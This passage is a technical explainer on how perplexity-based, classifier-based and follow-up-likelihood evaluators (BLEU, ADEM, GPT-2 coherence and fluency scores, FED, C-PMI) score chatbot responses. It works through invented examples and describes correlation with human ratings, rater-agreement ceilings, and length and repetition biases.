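# Perplexity-based and classifier-based evaluators for dialogue responses: how they work and where they fail

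## What a dialogue evaluator does and how it is checked against people

A dialogue evaluator, often called a metric in research papers, is a program that scores the quality of a chatbot's response without a human rater. Developers use evaluators because human judgement is slow and expensive. Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021) observe in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* that teams usually keep human judgement for the final evaluation and rely on automatic scores while they are still designing a chatbot. Most evaluators built between 2017 and 2022 fall into two kinds. Some use the probability that a language model assigns to a response, or to a particular user reaction after it. Others use a classifier trained to tell real responses from mismatched, damaged or machine-written ones. Newer evaluators often prompt a large language model for a rating instead. Researchers test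 all of these evaluators by comparing their scores with ratings from people.

### One conversation, several good responses

A dialogue evaluator scores a single turn, called the response. The turns before it are the context. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone asks John what he wants to do tonight, and John suggests a movie. "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active" and "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" are both reasonable responses, though they share no words.

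Dialogue researchers at first borrowed their evaluators from machine translation. The best known, BLEU, measures how many of a response's words and short word sequences also occur in a reference response, which a person gave in the same context. If the first reply above is the reference, the second gets a BLEU score of 0. This is less of a problem in translation, because a sentence has fairly few reasonable translations. BLEU also ignores the context, so it scores a response the same whether or not the response fits what was said before. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* that a suggestion to do something active is a fine answer to a movie invitation but irrelevant to a question about good recent movies.

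Liu and colleagues tested how well nine scores based on word overlap or word similarity agree with human ratings. They took 20 contexts from Twitter and 20 from technical help chats about the Ubuntu operating system, and gave each context five responses, ranging from a randomly drawn sentence to a human answer. Volunteers from a computer science department rated the responses from 1 to 5. On Twitter, the best score had a correlation of 0.36 with the ratings, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. On Ubuntu, none of the scores had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings.

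Several references per context would help, but nobody can collect every acceptable answer, so most later evaluators do not use references. Yeh and colleagues describe an evaluator as a function that takes a context c, a response r and a reference g and returns a score s. A reference-free evaluator needs only c and r.

### Log-likelihood and perplexity

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token of a text, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. Such products soon become tiny, so in practice programs add logarithms, and the sum is the text's log-likelihood. It still falls with every added token. Perplexity removes that effect of length: it is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token,

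perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N ).

Take the response "Sure, sounds fun" to John's proposal, and count the comma as a token. Imagine that a language model, having read the context, assigns these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.20 | −1.609 |
| , | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| sounds | 0.10 | −2.303 |
| fun | 0.16 | −1.833 |
| Whole response | 0.0016 | −6.438 |

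The average negative log-likelihood is 6.438 / 4 = 1.609, so the perplexity is exp(1.609) = 5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model. If the last word were "Byzantine", with a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity would jump from 5 to about 32, even though the other three tokens were the same.

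Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, give the perplexity of one set of *Wall Street Journal* text under three simple models: 962 for a model that uses only word frequency, 170 for one that also uses the preceding word, and 109 for one that uses the preceding two. They add that perplexities from two models are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary.

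### Two meanings of "perplexity"

Dialogue researchers use the word "perplexity" in two ways that are easy to confuse. In one, they measure how well different chatbots predict the next human turn in a fixed set of conversations between people, so the result describes the chatbot. The best-known case is Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, presented in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020). The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 on held-out conversations. Raters judged whether each of the chatbot's responses made sense and whether it was specific to the context, and the team averaged the percentages of responses that met each criterion. Across versions of Meena, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variance in this average (R² = 0.93).

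In the other use, a fixed outside language model scores different texts. It takes a context and a response, whoever wrote them, and the perplexity it assigns is the score for that one response.

Meena's result gives little support to this second use. It shows that chatbots that predict human conversation better also converse better, at least among versions of one system, but it does not show that the more predictable of two responses is better. The practical requirements also differ, since an outside model needs only the text. Liu and colleagues left a chatbot's own perplexity out of their comparison because it does not score individual responses, and because chatbots that pick their replies from a stored collection have no such perplexity. Yeh and colleagues left it out because they had no access to the chatbots behind their rated responses.

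### Classifiers, BERT and GPT-2

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, usually by computing a probability for each category. For a dialogue evaluator, the positive examples, labelled "good", are typically real responses in their original contexts. Researchers can create negative examples, labelled "bad", without asking people to rate responses, for instance by moving a real response into an unrelated conversation. After training, the probability that the classifier assigns to "good" serves as the quality score.

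Most of these classifiers start from BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018, or from one of its relatives. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Masked Language Models*, BERT's main training task picked 15% of the tokens in a text, hid most of them, and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. A second task closely resembles dialogue evaluation. BERT received pairs of sentences and learned to classify whether the two were adjacent in the corpus, as half of them were, or whether the second had been drawn at random from elsewhere in it.

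Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained language model to a new task. Developers add a small classifier on top of the network and continue training on a modest set of labelled examples, so the classifier can use what the network has already learned about language. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, predicts each token from the ones before it. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities it assigns to those tokens, so GPT-2 is a natural choice for likelihood scores. BERT predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it, so its probabilities cannot simply be multiplied to get the probability of a sentence.

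### Learning from human scores: ADEM

A more direct way to build an evaluator is to train it on human ratings. Lowe and colleagues did this in 2017 with ADEM. They collected 4,104 responses to Twitter conversations from three chatbots and from people, and crowdworkers scored them for appropriateness from 1 to 5. To save money, the team collected only one score per response.

ADEM turns the context, the reference response and the candidate response into vectors **c**, **r** and **r̂**, using a neural network that had first learned to produce conversation. It then computes

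score = (**c**ᵀM**r̂** + **r**ᵀN**r̂** − α) / β.

The first term measures how well the candidate fits the context, and the second how well it fits the reference. The constants α and β bring the result into the range of the rating scale. Training adjusts the matrices M and N to minimise the squared difference between this score and the human one. On 616 responses outside its training data, ADEM's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the human scores, compared with 0.05 for BLEU-2. Because squared error penalises large errors heavily, ADEM tended to keep its scores close to the average.

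ADEM still needs a reference, and researchers later misled it with deliberately altered responses. But the field turned away from this design mainly because it trains on human ratings. These cost money, and Yeh and colleagues say that an evaluator trained on them may fit the topics and chatbots in its training data too closely. ADEM's own results partly support this. When Lowe and colleagues removed one source of responses from the training data and tested on that source, the correlation with human ratings averaged 0.15 over the four sources, though part of the drop probably comes from the narrower range of quality within a single source. Evaluators that use manufactured negatives or likelihoods avoid the cost of labelling training data, and their developers need human ratings only to check the finished evaluator.

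### Computing the agreement

For that check, raters score a set of responses, usually several raters to a response, and researchers average the ratings and compute a correlation with the evaluator's scores. Here are five invented responses to John's proposal, with invented numbers:

| Response | Mean human rating | Human rank | Evaluator score | Evaluator rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
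| Great, which one? | 4.6 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| I'd rather go climbing. | 4.2 | 2 | 0.40 | 3 | 1 |
| I don't know. | 2.9 | 3 | 0.80 | 2 | 1 |
| Movie see a go. | 1.4 | 4 | 0.10 | 5 | 1 |
| Lima is in Peru. | 1.2 | 5 | 0.30 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman correlation compares the two rankings. With n responses and no ties it equals 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)), here 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall correlation goes through all pairs of responses and subtracts the share that the evaluator puts in the wrong order from the share in the right order: 8 of the 10 pairs are right, so it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how close they come to a straight line, which gives 0.70. Same data, three figures, so a Kendall value from one paper and a Spearman value from another are not comparable. The gap can be wide in practice. For BLEU-3 on Twitter, Liu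 and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.34 and a Pearson correlation of 0.14, because nearly all the scores lay close to zero and only their order carried any information. (Since low perplexity is supposed to be good, evaluators that use it reverse the sign first.)

The example also shows that a fairly high correlation can hide a recurring flaw. The imaginary evaluator scores "I don't know" above a good suggestion, and its correlation reaches 0.8 mostly because it ranks the two very bad responses last. Among the three sensible responses alone, the Spearman correlation is 0.5.

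These are all turn-level correlations, computed over single responses. For system-level correlation, researchers first average the ratings and the evaluator's scores for each chatbot, then correlate the averages. The two can differ widely. ADEM had a Pearson correlation of 0.44 at turn level and 0.95 at system level, though the second figure is based on only four points, one of them for the human-written responses. Averaging does help, because random errors in individual ratings cancel out. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, had crowdworkers chat with ten chatbots and rate them, then repeated the study, and the two sets of system scores correlated at 0.97. They also warn against reading much into a "significant" correlation. A low p-value is evidence only that the correlation isn't zero, and with enough responses even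 a weak correlation produces one.

### What the raters' agreement allows

Raters often disagree. In the Meena study, Adiwardana and colleagues had five crowdworkers label each response. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.42 for whether a response made sense and 0.30 for whether it was specific. Results also depend on which question raters are asked. The study included a trivial chatbot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its responses sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot, but they rated none of its responses specific, compared with 39% for DialoGPT.

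Disagreement puts a ceiling on the correlation that any evaluator can reach. Imagine a perfect one, whose score for each response is exactly the average that an unlimited panel of such raters would give. The real average comes from a few people and contains noise, so even the perfect scores will not match it. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, and *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) both derive the limit for Pearson correlation. If V is the variance of true quality across responses, v the average variance of single ratings around a response's true quality, and n the number of raters per response, then

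ceiling = √( V / (V + v/n) ).

When v is twice as large as V, the ceiling is 0.58 for one rater, 0.77 for three and 0.91 for ten. ADEM's test set had one rating per response, so part of the gap between its correlation of 0.43 and 1 comes from the raters. Cumlin also shows that the square of the ceiling estimates the correlation between two separate rounds of rating by similar people. For one collection of rated speech clips, that estimate was 0.26, which puts the ceiling near 0.5.

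The same reasoning can rule out noise. When Liu and colleagues split their volunteers into two random halves, the ratings from the two halves correlated at about 0.95, so unreliable raters cannot explain BLEU's poor results. Agreement was also high in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), where nine people rated 300 responses and the ratings of any two people correlated at 0.97 on average. It was much lower in *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), a study of practice consultations for medical students. Two people rated each of 12 dialogues, and their agreement on coherence was slightly below zero. A language model's coherence scores still correlated at 0.76 with the average of their ratings, but this figure is hard to interpret because the raters did not agree with each other.

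Raters can agree with one another and still be rating the wrong thing. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, noted that a low correlation may mean only that the evaluator and the raters are measuring different aspects of quality. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, gave an example from news summaries rather than dialogue. One language model's scores for 1,600 summaries correlated at 0.55 with the ratings of three experts and at 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were not careless, since each one's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But their ratings depended on which article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system had written it, while the experts' ratings differed between systems. It is unclear why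 the two groups diverged. They had the same instructions, but the experts rated twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round.

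## Scoring a response by its likelihood under GPT-2

A language model usually assigns a higher probability to a response that fits the conversation than to one that doesn't, and some evaluators rely only on this. For example, *Towards Holistic and Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Generation* (Pang, Nijkamp et al., 2020) uses GPT-2 to compute one score for coherence (how well a response fits the context) and another for fluency (how natural its wording is).

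### The coherence score

In their test, the context is a single turn, the one just before the response. GPT-2 receives the context followed by the response, and the raw coherence score is the average log-probability of the response's tokens:

raw coherence = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T.

T is the number of tokens in the response, and each p is the probability of one token given the context and the response's earlier tokens. The average covers only the response's tokens, not the context's. The raw score is the negative logarithm of the response's perplexity. "Sure, sounds fun" has a perplexity of 5, so its raw score would be −1.609. A raw score of −3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, and −8 to about 3,000.

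GPT-2's training data came from web pages, which seldom resemble small talk, so Pang and colleagues fine-tuned its smallest version, with 12 layers, on DailyDialog, a collection of 13,118 human-written conversations about everyday life. They joined each context and its response into one text and trained the model to predict the next token. This requires no human ratings or negative examples. After fine-tuning, the model's perplexity on DailyDialog's test conversations was 16.5, which corresponds to an average log-probability of about −2.8 per token.

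Raw scores are hard to interpret because they are negative and have no lower limit, so a few absurd tokens can produce an extreme value. Pang and colleagues rescale them to run from 0 to 1. They take the 5th percentile of the raw scores in a dataset as the floor, raise any lower score to the floor, and compute

coherence = 1 − max(raw, floor) / floor.

With a floor of −8, a raw score of −3 becomes 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. A raw score of −10 is below the floor, so it counts as −8 and becomes 0. But the floor depends on the other responses in the dataset, so the same response gets another score when the dataset changes:

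| Floor of the dataset | Raw score of −3 becomes | Raw score of −10 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| −8 | 0.625 | 0 |
| −12 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

A dataset with many terrible responses has a low floor, which raises the rescaled scores of all its other responses. This does little harm within one dataset, because the rescaling preserves the order of the responses, except for ties among the lowest 5%, and so barely affects Spearman correlation. But comparing rescaled scores across datasets can mislead. If a developer gave each of two chatbots its own floor, a raw score of −4 with a floor of −12 would become 0.67, while a better raw score of −3 with a floor of −5 would become 0.40. *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* (2026) also uses a fluency score between 0 and 1, but computes it directly from each text's own GPT-2 perplexity.

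### The fluency score

The raw fluency score is the same average, except that GPT-2 receives only the response. After John suggests a movie, the reply "Lima is in Peru" should get a good fluency score and a poor coherence score. "Movie see a go" should do badly on both, because a garbled sentence is improbable with or without a context. The coherence score therefore also measures fluency. Human ratings of coherence and fluency overlap too. They correlated at 0.42 when five people rated 50 dialogues, and Pang and colleagues attribute this mainly to raters judging inarticulate responses incoherent.

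### The original test

To get responses for rating, Pang and colleagues trained one chatbot on DailyDialog, using an LSTM, an older type of neural network than GPT-2. The chatbot drew each word from its k most probable candidates, with k set to 1, 10 or 100. At k = 1 it always used the most probable word, and at k = 100 it could use quite unlikely ones. The team selected 200 context-response pairs of widely varying quality for the coherence test and 200 responses for the fluency test. Ten crowdworkers rated them from 1 to 5. For comparison, the team scored coherence with a BERT version of RUBER, a classifier that learns to tell real responses from randomly chosen ones.

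| | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherence** | | |
| RUBER with BERT | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2, not fine-tuned | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Mean agreement between raters | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| **Fluency** | | |
| GPT-2, not fine-tuned | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Mean agreement between raters | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Fine-tuning made the largest difference to fluency. A likely reason is that GPT-2 scores fluency without context, so only fine-tuning adapts its predictions to conversation. Some of the gain may be superficial, because DailyDialog has odd spacing around apostrophes, as in "I’ d rather". This spacing is rare in ordinary web text and would lower a response's probability under the original GPT-2.

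The fine-tuned coherence score had a Pearson correlation of 0.67 with the average of the ten raters, while each rater's correlation with the average of the other nine was 0.61 on average. This doesn't mean the score judges coherence better than a person does, because one person's ratings contain noise that averaging ten people's ratings mostly removes. Under the same assumptions as the ceiling formula above, the raters' 0.61 implies that a perfect evaluator would reach about 0.94, well above the score's 0.67.

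The test was also fairly easy. Yeh and colleagues point out that responses of very different quality are easier to tell apart, because the bad ones may break grammar rules or contain simple mistakes. An evaluator can rank such responses without judging which of two sensible replies suits the context better. In the study, one response to a remark about paid vacation and a five-day workweek included the words "I could take a margin card for you to travel to a company". On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave it 0.20, and its coherence score was 0.19. RUBER gave it 0.97, perhaps because "travel" and "company" are related to "vacation" and "workweek".

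The sampling method probably also helped likelihood track quality, because raising k makes a chatbot choose less probable words, and the score measures how probable the words are. If the bad responses had been fluent but factually wrong, likelihood might have been a poorer guide to their quality.

Yeh and colleagues later ran the evaluator on the same 200 pairs and again got a Spearman correlation of 0.76. GRADE, a newer classifier also trained on DailyDialog, reached 0.70, and its Pearson correlation was slightly higher than the evaluator's (0.678 against 0.670). The evaluator's wide lead over RUBER was therefore partly due to RUBER being an early classifier. Yeh and colleagues did not recheck the fluency result, because the published data do not clearly separate contexts from responses. On most other rated datasets, the evaluator's correlations were much lower.

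### What dividing by length does

Without the division by T, the coherence score would strongly favour short responses, because each extra token lowers the sum. For example, a two-token reply that averages −2 per token sums to −4, while a twelve-token reply that averages −1.5 sums to −18. The short reply scores much higher, although its tokens are less predictable. Dividing by length, known as length normalisation, reverses the ranking.

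*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the same problem in multiple-choice tests, where the shortest answer often has the highest summed log-probability. It lists two alternatives to dividing by the number of tokens. One is to divide by the number of bytes, which doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens. The other is to subtract the log-probability the model gives the answer without the question. In dialogue, subtracting the response's log-probability without the context would show how much the context raises the probability of the response.

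Length still affects the score after averaging, because later tokens follow more text and are usually easier to predict. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that log-probabilities rose steadily from the start of a response to its end, so longer responses had higher averages. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in 2,786 passages from well-regarded Wikipedia articles. Under GPT-2-large, most passages shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000. Longer passages had lower perplexities, which became fairly stable only above 100 tokens. Two sentences about the emperor Nero had perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9 separately, and 60.6 when joined.

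Most chat responses are short. Those in Pang and colleagues' coherence test averaged about 15 words, within the range where Wang and colleagues found perplexity least stable. This may affect the coherence score less than the fluency score, because the context helps GPT-2 predict even the first token.

Repetition also lowers perplexity. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each passage once, the average perplexity fell from 412 to 36, and perplexity rose in only 2% of the passages. When they repeated just the last token, the average fell to 235, but perplexity rose in 70% of the passages, so a minority with extreme values must have produced the drop.

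The average also depends on how a model splits words. In the tests in *Under the Influence* (2026), which compares the probabilities of paired sentences, "himself" is two tokens, while other reflexive pronouns are one. The second piece of a split word is often almost certain once the first has appeared, which raises the average. *LBR* (2026) reports a related problem in recommendation systems that score the names of items. Summing token log-probabilities favoured short names, and dividing the sum by length could favour long ones, because the division treats every token as equally informative.

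### Which model, which training data, how much context

A larger model seems to make little difference. Pang and colleagues also tried the 24-layer GPT-2 and got much the same results. *Investigating the Impact of Pre-trained Language Models on Dialog Evaluation* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2021) compared pretrained models, without fine-tuning, on three rated dialogue datasets. For length-normalised log-probability, size made a noticeable difference only for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, whose large version had a Spearman correlation about 0.04 higher than its base version.

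The type of model mattered more. RoBERTa had the highest average correlation, 0.18, followed by BERT with 0.16. For these two models, the score was the average log-probability of the original tokens, with each token hidden in turn. DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on Reddit conversations, reached 0.11, although it was the only model in the comparison built for dialogue. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it did badly because Reddit's casual style differs from the more careful language of the test conversations.

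That explanation fits the gains from fine-tuning on DailyDialog, and there is similar evidence from stories. In *Modeling Event Salience in Narratives via Barthes' Cardinal Functions*, Otake, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) looked for the important sentences in 15 Russian folktales by removing each sentence and measuring how much the average log-likelihood of the rest of the story fell. The method generally worked better when GPT-2 had lower perplexity on the folktales. But they compared only three versions of GPT-2, one of which they had fine-tuned on the same folktales they used for testing.

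Zhang and colleagues found far lower correlations than Pang and colleagues did, and one reason may be that they averaged log-probabilities over the tokens of the context as well as the response. In one of their datasets, contexts average 236 words and responses 22, according to Yeh and colleagues, so the response has less than a tenth of the weight in the score. If one response has an average log-probability of −2 and another −4, that difference changes the combined score by only about 0.17, which differences between contexts can easily outweigh.

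*From Rational Answers to Emotional Resonance* (2025) also computes perplexity over the query and response together, using Llama 3.1. This does less harm there because the paper compares emotional and ordinary responses to the same queries. *YIELD* (2026), which measures how well chatbots predict human turns, gives the model the context but excludes the context's tokens from the perplexity calculation.

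### Adding up a whole conversation

Nedelchev, Lehmann and Usbeck (*Language Model Transformers as Evaluators for Open-domain Dialogues*, 2020) used language models to score entire conversations. They scored 2,154 conversations from ConvAI1 and 2,237 from ConvAI2, two competitions in which people talked with a chatbot and then rated the conversation. With GPT-2, they computed the probability of each token in a turn, given the previous turn. They averaged these probabilities within each turn, without taking logarithms, and summed the averages over the conversation.

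Averaging plain probabilities makes the score much less sensitive than perplexity to a single absurd word. For "Sure, sounds fun", the average probability is 0.24. Replacing "fun" with "Byzantine" lowers it only to 0.20 but raises the perplexity more than sixfold. Adding up the turns' scores can give long conversations higher totals even when their turns are much less probable. Twenty turns at 0.15 total 3.0, while five turns at 0.4 total 2.0.

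GPT-2's scores had a Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.07 on ConvAI1 and 0.32 on ConvAI2. BERT's scores correlated better, at 0.27 and 0.49. They came from its next-sentence prediction classifier, which computes the probability that one turn follows another, so they are not likelihoods in the same sense as GPT-2's. Larger versions of the models improved the results little or not at all.

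Length probably explains much of the agreement. When Nedelchev and colleagues averaged the scores over the turns instead of adding them up, the correlations fell almost to zero. They found that longer conversations tended to get better ratings, and that many short, poorly rated ones contained repetitive turns or a chatbot that did not respond.

Another of their results supports this reading. When the team replaced each actual word's probability with that of GPT-2's top choice at that position, the correlations rose to 0.26 and 0.48. Nedelchev and colleagues suggest that the language models could sometimes have produced a better-fitting reply than the competition's chatbots. A simpler explanation may be that the top choice's probability probably varies less from turn to turn than the actual word's, which would bring the sum closer to a plain count of turns.

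### Perplexity as a routine measure

Researchers who build chatbots often report GPT-2 perplexity alongside other automatic measures. In *Learning to Generate Prompts for Dialogue Generation through Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Chi and colleagues (2022) trained a program to write prompts that steer a chatbot towards a given emotion or topic. They reported the perplexity of the chatbot's responses given the input, a coherence score from a classifier, and Self-BLEU, which measures how much the responses resemble one another.

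One of their comparisons shows why perplexity should be used with other measures. With one version of the prompt writer, the perplexity of DialoGPT's responses fell from 20.4 to 8.7, which on its own would suggest better language. But the coherence score also fell, from 0.75 to 0.39, and Self-BLEU rose from 0.89 to 0.94, so the responses had apparently become less relevant and more alike.

The practice continued in 2025 and 2026. *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) measures the coherence of dialogues with perplexity under GPT-2-large, alongside ratings from GPT-4o. Some papers use a newer model. *IP-Dialog* (2025), for example, measures fluency with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Outside dialogue, *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) and *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026)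 still use GPT-2-large to score the output of new kinds of text generators. Keeping the older model has an advantage, since perplexities under different models are hard to compare.

Recent papers are often more careful about interpreting low perplexity. Both studies of text generators report token variety alongside perplexity, because repetitive text can have low perplexity. Using a newer scoring model does not solve this problem. In a small set of examples in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the 13-billion-parameter model OLMo2 assigned its lowest perplexities to a repetitive text and a very simple one, and its highest to a well-formed text that used the word "carrot" in an unusual way.

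Generated text can also be more predictable than human writing. In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), a study of rewriting AI text in a human style, the human reference texts had a GPT-2 perplexity of 23.7. Text from two versions of the language model BART scored about 27, and text from Mistral-7B scored 9.0. The paper treats Mistral-7B's low score as a sign of overly smooth writing rather than superior fluency, though it allows that differences in register or sentence structure may explain part of the gap.

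*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses perplexity to diagnose a model that imitates human users, rather than to score quality. If the model assigns low perplexity to its own turns and high perplexity to real human turns, it is consistent with itself but a poor match for real users. Other dialogue researchers now measure fluency without perplexity. In *DecoupledESC* (2025), a study of emotional-support chatbots, a large language model rates each response's fluency from 0 to 5 using the conversation and written criteria.

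## Scoring a response by the likelihood of a follow-up

Users often react to a bad response. They may write "What are you trying to say?" if it makes no sense, or change the subject if it is dull. An evaluator has only the context and the response, so Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, used a language model in place of the user. Their evaluator, FED (fine-grained evaluation of dialog), computes the probability DialoGPT assigns to certain fixed remarks, called follow-ups, after the response. A response counts as interesting if "Wow! Very interesting" is a more probable follow-up than "That's really boring". FED needs no reference responses or training data.

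### How FED computes a score

FED scores 18 qualities. Eight apply to single responses, such as whether a response is interesting, relevant or fluent, and ten apply to whole conversations, such as consistency and depth of topic. Mehri and Eskenazi wrote up to four positive follow-ups for each quality and between one and four negative ones. For a context c and a response r,

score = Σ log p(positive follow-up | c, r) − Σ log p(negative follow-up | c, r).

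The overall score is the average of the scores for the separate qualities. DialoGPT receives only the response for most single-response qualities, but the entire conversation for relevance, correctness and all the whole-conversation qualities.

Here is an example with invented log-likelihoods. John has suggested a movie, and three chatbots respond:

| Follow-up | "I'd rather go climbing." | "I don't know." | "Which cinema is nearest?" |
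|---|---|---|---|
| That's really interesting! | −9 | −12 | −15 |
| Wow that is really interesting. | −13 | −16 | −19 |
| That's really boring. | −12 | −11 | −16 |
| That's not very interesting. | −14 | −13 | −18 |
| **Score from all four** | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| **Score from the negative two** | 26 | 24 | 34 |

With all four follow-ups, climbing gets the best score and "I don't know" the worst. With only the negative follow-ups, the question about the cinema scores best by a wide margin. John would probably answer it rather than comment on it, so all the stock remarks become unlikely, including the negative ones. The positive follow-ups cancel this effect, but Mehri and Eskenazi left them out for some qualities because they would sound unnatural. For example, people complain about irrelevant responses but seldom praise relevant ones.

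Long follow-ups can also weigh more than short ones, because a log-likelihood is a sum over tokens. If one response makes every token of a follow-up 10% more probable than another response does, the score changes by 0.29 for a three-token follow-up and by 0.76 for an eight-token one. In practice the difference may be smaller, since the first words of a set phrase make the last ones almost certain.

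Two later papers give a different account of FED's calculation. *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood* (De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues, 2022) states that FED computes the likelihood of the conversation, the response and the follow-up together, not just that of the follow-up. *C-PMI* (Ren, Sidhu and colleagues, 2023) also describes an average over the whole sequence. This matters a lot when a quality has no positive follow-ups. Suppose the conversation and response have 95 tokens with an average log-probability of −3, and the follow-up has five tokens that sum to −10. The average over all 100 tokens is −2.95. If the follow-up becomes about 150 times less probable, its sum falls to −15, but the average falls by only 0.05. If instead the conversation and response become slightly less predictable, at −3.2 per token, the average falls by 0.19.

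With one positive and one negative follow-up of the same length, the conversation's share of the score cancels out. With only negative follow-ups, that share remains with its sign reversed, so the score improves when DialoGPT assigns the conversation a lower likelihood. Pang and colleagues' coherence score instead rewards a higher likelihood.

### FED's results

To test FED, Mehri and Eskenazi collected ratings of 124 conversations that the Meena team had published: 40 between people and Meena, 44 between people and an older chatbot called Mitsuku, and 40 between two people. Five crowdworkers rated each conversation and three responses from it, without knowing which system had taken part. For most qualities, they could choose "no", "somewhat" or "yes". Mehri and Eskenazi removed the rating furthest from the average if it was more than half a standard deviation away.

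They tried four versions of DialoGPT, with 345 or 762 million parameters, trained either from GPT-2 or from scratch. The main one was the larger version trained from GPT-2. These are the Spearman correlations with the average ratings:

| Quality | Main version | Other three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 0.408 | 0.388 to 0.431 |
| Engaging | 0.318 | 0.268 to 0.285 |
| Specific | 0.267 | 0.260 to 0.326 |
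| Fluent | 0.224 | 0.133 to 0.184 |
| Semantically appropriate | 0.155 | 0.040 to 0.177 |
| Relevant | 0.152 | −0.027 to 0.028 |
| Correct | 0.133 | 0.000 to 0.037 |
| Understandable | 0.111 | 0.047 to 0.075 |
| Overall, single responses | 0.209 | 0.092 to 0.122 |
| Overall, whole conversations | 0.443 | 0.355 to 0.401 |

The result for interesting responses holds across all four versions, but the result for relevance is close to zero in the other three. Mehri and Eskenazi had also used the main version to adjust the follow-ups slightly on ten of the conversations, which may have given that version a small advantage.

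Whole conversations were probably easier to rank because their quality varied more. On a scale from 1 to 5, conversations between people averaged 4.60 overall and those with Mitsuku 3.10. For single responses, the averages were 3.85 and 3.81. An evaluator could therefore get much of the higher correlation just by telling the three kinds of conversation apart.

Other researchers got different figures on the same data. When Yeh and colleagues ran FED, its overall correlation was 0.09 for single responses and 0.32 for whole conversations, where it was still among the best evaluators they tested. For fluency, the original paper reported a correlation of 0.224. Ren and colleagues got 0.015 when they reimplemented FED, and an earlier paper they cite reported −0.134. It's not clear why the figures differ so much.

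### Is Reddit the reason?

Mehri and Eskenazi attribute the uneven results to DialoGPT's training on Reddit. Some Reddit comments are interesting and others are dull, and this affects the replies they get. But nearly all of them are understandable, and in a forum with many participants, people seldom point out that someone has contradicted an earlier comment. DialoGPT would have had little chance to learn when people are likely to complain that a comment is confusing or contradictory.

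Some of the results fit this explanation. The correlation was only 0.111 for whether a response was understandable and 0.116 for whether a chatbot was consistent. Other results fit less well. Depth of topic had one of FED's highest correlations, at 0.476, but the only follow-up that De Bruyn and colleagues list for it is "Stop changing the topic so much", which is unlikely to be a common remark on Reddit. If FED does score the whole sequence, another possible explanation is that, with only negative follow-ups, it favours conversations that are hard to predict, which may also tend to be deeper and more varied. The correlation for diversity, which also has only negative follow-ups in the list, was high too, at 0.420.

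The same flaw could have lowered the correlation for relevance. Relevance and correctness have no positive follow-ups, and they are the two single-response qualities for which DialoGPT received the entire conversation. A relevant response is usually more predictable than an irrelevant one, so a score that rewards unpredictability would tend to rank the irrelevant response higher.

The ratings had little variation to predict. On a scale from 1 to 3, average relevance was between 2.74 and 2.88 for Mitsuku, Meena and people, and average interest was between 2.30 and 2.58. Ranking responses by relevance is hard for any evaluator when nearly all of them are relevant.

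Ren and colleagues kept DialoGPT and the follow-ups but changed the scorer. Where LL is the average log-likelihood per token and f the follow-up, they computed

C-PMI = LL(c, r, f) + LL(f) − LL(c, f) − LL(r, f).

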